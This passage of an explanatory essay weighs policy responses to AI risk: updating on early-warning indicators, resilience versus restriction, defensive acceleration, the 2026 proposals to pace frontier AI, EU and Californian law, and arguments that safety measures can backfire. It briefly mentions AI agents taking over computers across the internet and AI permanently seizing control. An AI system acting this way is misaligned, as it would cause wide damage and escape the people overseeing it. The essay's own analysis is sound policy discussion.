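Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. The tournament specialists gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the correct ratio may be little higher than the ratio for a single result. It also concerns AI progress and is not direct evidence about catastrophe. In October 2025,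 the incident database held 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents, so treating each report as a separate piece of evidence would overstate the weight of the evidence more than fourfold.

### Writing down in advance what would change an estimate

People who decide what a result means only after seeing it can fit almost anything to their existing view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to prevent this. The project brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs most.

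A person can work out in advance how much one indicator should change their estimate. Suppose they give a 30 per cent chance to the claim that AI has multiplied background risk by at least 1.5. They think the indicator has an 80 per cent chance of passing a set level by 2028 if the claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. If it passes that level, their estimate should rise to 63 per cent. If it does not, their estimate should fall to 10 per cent. Anyone who would raise the estimate in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second has made a mistake, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must add up to zero.

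The record should also specify how to adjust for the amount of use, who will collect the data and what would invalidate the test, such as a change in the definition of an incident. Otherwise, either side can explain away an unwelcome result.

The Federation of American Scientists, in the briefing that accompanies its joint report with the Future of Life Institute, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind and whether they expect it in time to act. It also recommends tying early-warning indicators to particular decisions.

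Likelihood ratios give a rough estimate of how long it takes to detect a change in an indicator. If AI has doubled the indicator's rate from 10 to 20 events a year, the evidence will take about seven months on average to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a doubling. If the rate has doubled from one event a year to two, it will take about six years. A government that has to decide within two years whether hospitals may rely on a single AI provider could wait for the seven-month result but not the six-year one.

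## What the fragility argument does and does not tell policymakers

Suppose a government accepts that AI has doubled background risk, from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent a year. It still doesn't know whether to screen DNA orders, buy generators or delay the next AI model, because the increase could come from epidemics, outages, wars or a mixture of them. A critic could therefore call the fragility argument useless to policymakers, because a general increase in risk doesn't justify any particular measure.

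The charge is fair against the conclusion by itself, but weaker against premise 2, because anyone who defends that premise has to name the shocks that AI makes worse or the systems it weakens, and each of these suggests a remedy. Even the conclusion by itself has some use. If AI has doubled background risk, a resilience programme that removes a fifth of all risk is worth twice as much. For example, it would cut annual risk by 0.08 percentage points if background risk is 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 0.04 points if it is 0.2 per cent.

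Manheim draws policy conclusions from fragility in general. He thinks two of Bostrom's four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, restricting technology and effective global governance, would plausibly help. He thinks policing people and narrowing their motives would not, because fragile systems can collapse without anyone intending it. He recommends research on technologies that make systems sturdier, and describes resilience as a public good. It benefits everyone regardless of who pays, which gives governments a reason to fund resilience work that companies will not.

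The online essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes even fewer assumptions. It assumes that AI will change life very quickly and that people find rapid change hard to steer, and it takes no position on where the danger will come from. It concludes that we should want peace, the rule of law, a deep understanding of the technology, and governments and AI companies that can respond sensibly to surprises. The critic is partly right, because these were good aims before AI. A general argument like this mainly supports general measures, and policymakers would need evidence about a specific mechanism to justify a measure aimed at AI.

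### What each response depends on

The table compares five responses, using the numbered premises of the fragility argument.

| Response | What has to be true | Does it help if AI lowers background risk overall? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | AI's harms outweigh its protection (premise 4), or the transition to more capable AI is itself dangerous | Only by making the transition safer | Later medicines and economic growth, and perhaps a smaller lead over rival states |
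| Restricting specific dangerous uses | A named use adds to serious risks (premises 2 and 3) and does more harm than good | Yes | Lost research and defensive uses |
| General resilience | Preparation can stop shocks from growing (premise 1) | Yes, though there is less risk to remove | Spare capacity that stands idle in most years |
| Speeding up defensive technology | Defenders gain more from the new tools than attackers do | Yes | Research money, and some help to attackers |
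| Better monitoring | Results arrive in time to change a decision | Yes, by showing which restrictions are unnecessary | Staff, access to confidential data and the temptation to wait |

Of the five measures, only slowing development can depend on premise 4. Someone who does not know whether AI raises or lowers background risk overall can still support the other four.

### A worked choice between resilience and restriction

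Every figure in this example is illustrative. Background risk without AI is 0.2 per cent a year, and there is a probability p that AI adds another 0.2 percentage points. The government can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. A resilience programme would cut all risk by a fifth, wherever it comes from. A restriction on AI would halve the added risk and do nothing about the rest. The expected savings, in percentage points a year, are:

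resilience: 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.2p) = 0.04 + 0.04p

restriction: 0.5 × 0.2p = 0.1p

If the chance that AI adds the risk (p) is 50 per cent, resilience lowers the risk by 0.06 points and restriction lowers it by 0.05. The two reductions are equal when p is two thirds, so restriction is the better choice only if the government thinks p is higher than that.

The restriction might also block protective uses, such as software that detects outbreaks. If losing them adds L points to the yearly risk, whether or not AI is dangerous in other ways, restriction lowers the expected yearly risk by only 0.1p − L points. It is then better only if p exceeds (0.04 + L)/0.06. The next table shows how this and other changes affect the threshold.

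| Assumption | Restriction is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 67% |
| Restriction loses protection worth 0.005 points | 75% |
| Restriction loses protection worth 0.01 points | 83% |
| Restriction loses protection worth 0.02 points | Never better |
| Restriction removes nine-tenths of the added risk, with no loss of protection | 29% |
| Resilience cuts all risk by a tenth instead of a fifth | 25% |

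The last two rows show that the choice depends as much on how well each measure works as on whether AI is dangerous. A narrow restriction that removes most of a specific danger can be worthwhile even if p is fairly low. In the biology forecasts, for example, experts expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

The example can also be used to estimate the value of monitoring. With p at 50 per cent, the government chooses resilience and expects to save 0.06 points. If it could first find out whether AI adds the risk, it would choose restriction if AI does (saving 0.1 points) and resilience if AI does not (saving 0.04). The average saving would be 0.07 points, so perfect information would be worth an extra 0.01 points a year. It would be worth nothing to a government that would choose resilience whatever the answer.

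### Adapting to AI that is already widespread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who develops and uses AI becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It therefore proposes complementing these controls with adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

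Bernardi and colleagues divide these measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a cyber attack on a water company, prosecuting hackers would be avoidance, repairing software would be defence, and sending water tankers to households would be remedy. In the formula for the hazard rate, avoidance and defence mainly reduce the rate of shocks, while remedy reduces the chance that a shock grows. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, because AI capabilities will keep changing.

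In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should centre on resilience. They favour measures that help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something more dangerous, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They also want competition and openly available models, and argue that confining advanced AI to a few trusted companies would weaken resilience by creating single points of failure. This is a good objection to broad restrictions, because a fault at one provider can already interrupt many services. It is weaker against a narrow rule, such as one limiting AI's ability to help make viruses, because hospitals and power companies do not depend on that ability.

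The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as another layer of protection because developers' safeguards will sometimes fail. Its examples include strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools that detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions for unfamiliar threats.

None of these proposals comes with an estimate of how far it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so the cut of one fifth in the worked example may be far too large. Resilience also helps most with shocks that leave people able to recover. Food stocks would save lives after a war or an eruption, but would do little against an AI system that had permanently taken control. In its full report with the Future of Life Institute, the Federation of American Scientists adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". A company that could cheaply remove a dangerous ability from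 its model shouldn't leave the public to prepare for the consequences.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. This means developing technology quickly but favouring inventions that protect over those that help to attack or control. He names four areas: sturdier physical infrastructure, protection against disease, cyber security, and tools that help people judge information without a central authority deciding what is true.

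Many defensive tools also help attackers, but cleaning indoor air would be of almost no use to them. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in public buildings would slow an airborne epidemic whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack. They would be worth having even if AI lowered background risk. Their weakness is cost, since someone has to install and maintain them in many buildings before the epidemic starts.

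Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defence, doubts that it will always be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he supported making people legally liable for harm done with AI. He suggested that if liability proved too weak, governments should have a way to slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

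### The six recommendations from FAS and FLI

The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers combines most of these ideas in six recommendations. All six depend on government expertise, because officials who cannot evaluate an AI system have to rely on what its developer tells them.

| Recommendation | What it includes | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen testing | Tests over time, under stress and under attack, on systems as people really use them | What governments know |
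| Build early-warning indicators | Measures of how fast AI spreads, how long it works alone and how much AI research it does | What governments know |
| Match rules to capability | Security for powerful models, limits on access, and incident reports | The rate of shocks |
| Govern high-stakes uses | Independent evaluation, clear accountability, and staff who can really overrule the system | The rate of shocks and their growth |
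| Tilt the balance towards defence | Faster use of AI in cyber security, biosecurity and infrastructure, with safeguards on risky abilities | The rate of shocks and their growth |
| Invest in resilience | Backups, crisis response and coordination between sectors | The growth of shocks |

The Federation intends the package to work under different views of AI's future, and it largely does. Only the rules for powerful models and the safeguards on risky abilities restrict AI directly. The other measures would improve information or preparation even if fears about AI proved exaggerated. But the briefing doesn't estimate how much each recommendation would reduce risk, so it gives a government with a limited budget little help in choosing among them.

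### Calls to pace the frontier

Slowing AI development became a mainstream proposal in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal ways to control the speed of automated AI research. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability appear within a jurisdiction. They suggest America could start with its own companies and seek an international agreement later.

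On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

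Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

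The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX supported him, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Others distrusted his motives. The investor David Sacks asked why companies needed a law to stop them building superintelligence when they could decide not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, compared coordination among the largest developers to a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly as Anthropic is winning that race. These are reasons to have a public authority regulate AI development, but they leave open whether slowing down would make people safer.

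The two governments whose support matters most were unenthusiastic. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Amodei followed up on 30 November with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

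1. Developers assess risks when they start training a leading model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body or approved third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block their training, use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
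4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and regulators can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

Some critics wanted much more than a slowdown. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei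 gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If careful work and moderate caution are not enough, a delay of a few weeks or months will not make the next model safe.

The case for pacing depends much less on background risk than on the danger of the transition. Suppose AI permanently adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly background risk. Delaying it by a year avoids 0.2 points of risk. If researchers also use the year to cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 9 per cent, they avoid another point, five times as much. If AI would instead have lowered the yearly background risk by 0.1 points, the delay adds 0.1 points, but the safer transition still avoids one point. Someone can therefore reject the fragility argument completely and still support pacing, provided researchers learn enough during the delay to make the transition safer.

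Another argument for pacing does concern fragility. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move at their usual speed. Slower progress would give hospitals, regulators and software maintainers longer to prepare for each new capability, though this would help only if they used the time.

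One analyst's estimates weaken the claim, which critics often assume, that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink America's lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

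### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the language of the fragility argument. It covers systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

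The definition is broad, but each developer has to assess only its own models. The Act does not require anyone to assess the combined risk when banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on the same few models. In practice, named hazards get the most attention. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

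California's 2025 law on frontier AI is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The slow loss of skills or spare capacity would not count, however dangerous it became. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

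Two older laws deal with risks from many causes, and neither is mainly about AI. The 2022 American law that led to RAND's assessment requires the government to study global catastrophic risks and plan for the basic needs of survivors. An EU directive from the same year requires member states to assess natural and man-made threats to essential services such as energy, water, food and health. It also requires the most important operators to prepare for disruption. The directive is close to what the fragility argument recommends, because it aims to keep services running whatever disrupts them.

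No law appears to limit background risk itself. Such a limit would be almost impossible to enforce, because a court could not establish that one company had raised a yearly probability from 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. Legislators have good reason to write rules about named hazards instead, since a court can determine whether a company skipped a required test or failed to report an incident. Someone in government still has to look for dangers that those rules do not cover.

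The effect of safety rules also depends on which companies they cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire. Suitable rules for both companies can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason against regulating only the hospital or bank that uses a model and not the company that made it.

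### Whether safety measures can make things worse

Safety measures can also backfire by encouraging people to take more risk. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset some of the belts' benefit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the same concern about AI safety features. But a partial offset still leaves people safer. If belts cut deaths per crash by 40 per cent and drivers have 10 per cent more crashes, deaths fall by 34 per cent. Crashes would have to rise by two thirds to cancel the benefit.

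Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that safety measures can increase the expected harm by postponing failure. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. For AI, their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
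3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

These premises imply that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because those measures don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time. Manheim has a related worry that moderate spending on safety can make failures rarer but larger.

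Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply to the fragility argument. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose AI would either fail now and kill 10,000 people, or fail later, after better safety work, and kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the safety work is a mistake. If its chance is below 1 per cent, the safety work reduces expected deaths. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches, and preventing every disaster takes a precision that causing one does not. Even if protection usually kept pace with danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

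Others accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, unless the measures encourage faster development. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. General resilience is more like the handles and the net than the chalk, so their argument is weakest against it.

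A third group objects to judging a policy by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that AI is similar, because preventing small disasters might make AI look safe, attract investment and make a larger disaster happen sooner.

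The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Online readers of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues pointed out that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any reliable safety method. If companies would build more powerful systems anyway, safety work does not make an eventual failure much worse. Another reader objected that some safety advocates mainly want a halt, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful. The argument therefore supports slowing development, provided the slowdown lasts, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

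The problem is more serious for research that makes AI both safer and more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers avoid advancing general capabilities and report any such advances alongside their safety results. For example, making a model more accurate also makes it more capable, whereas training it to flag uncertain answers improves safety more directly. A government that funds safety research could require the same report, then check whether companies respond to a safer model by giving it riskier work.
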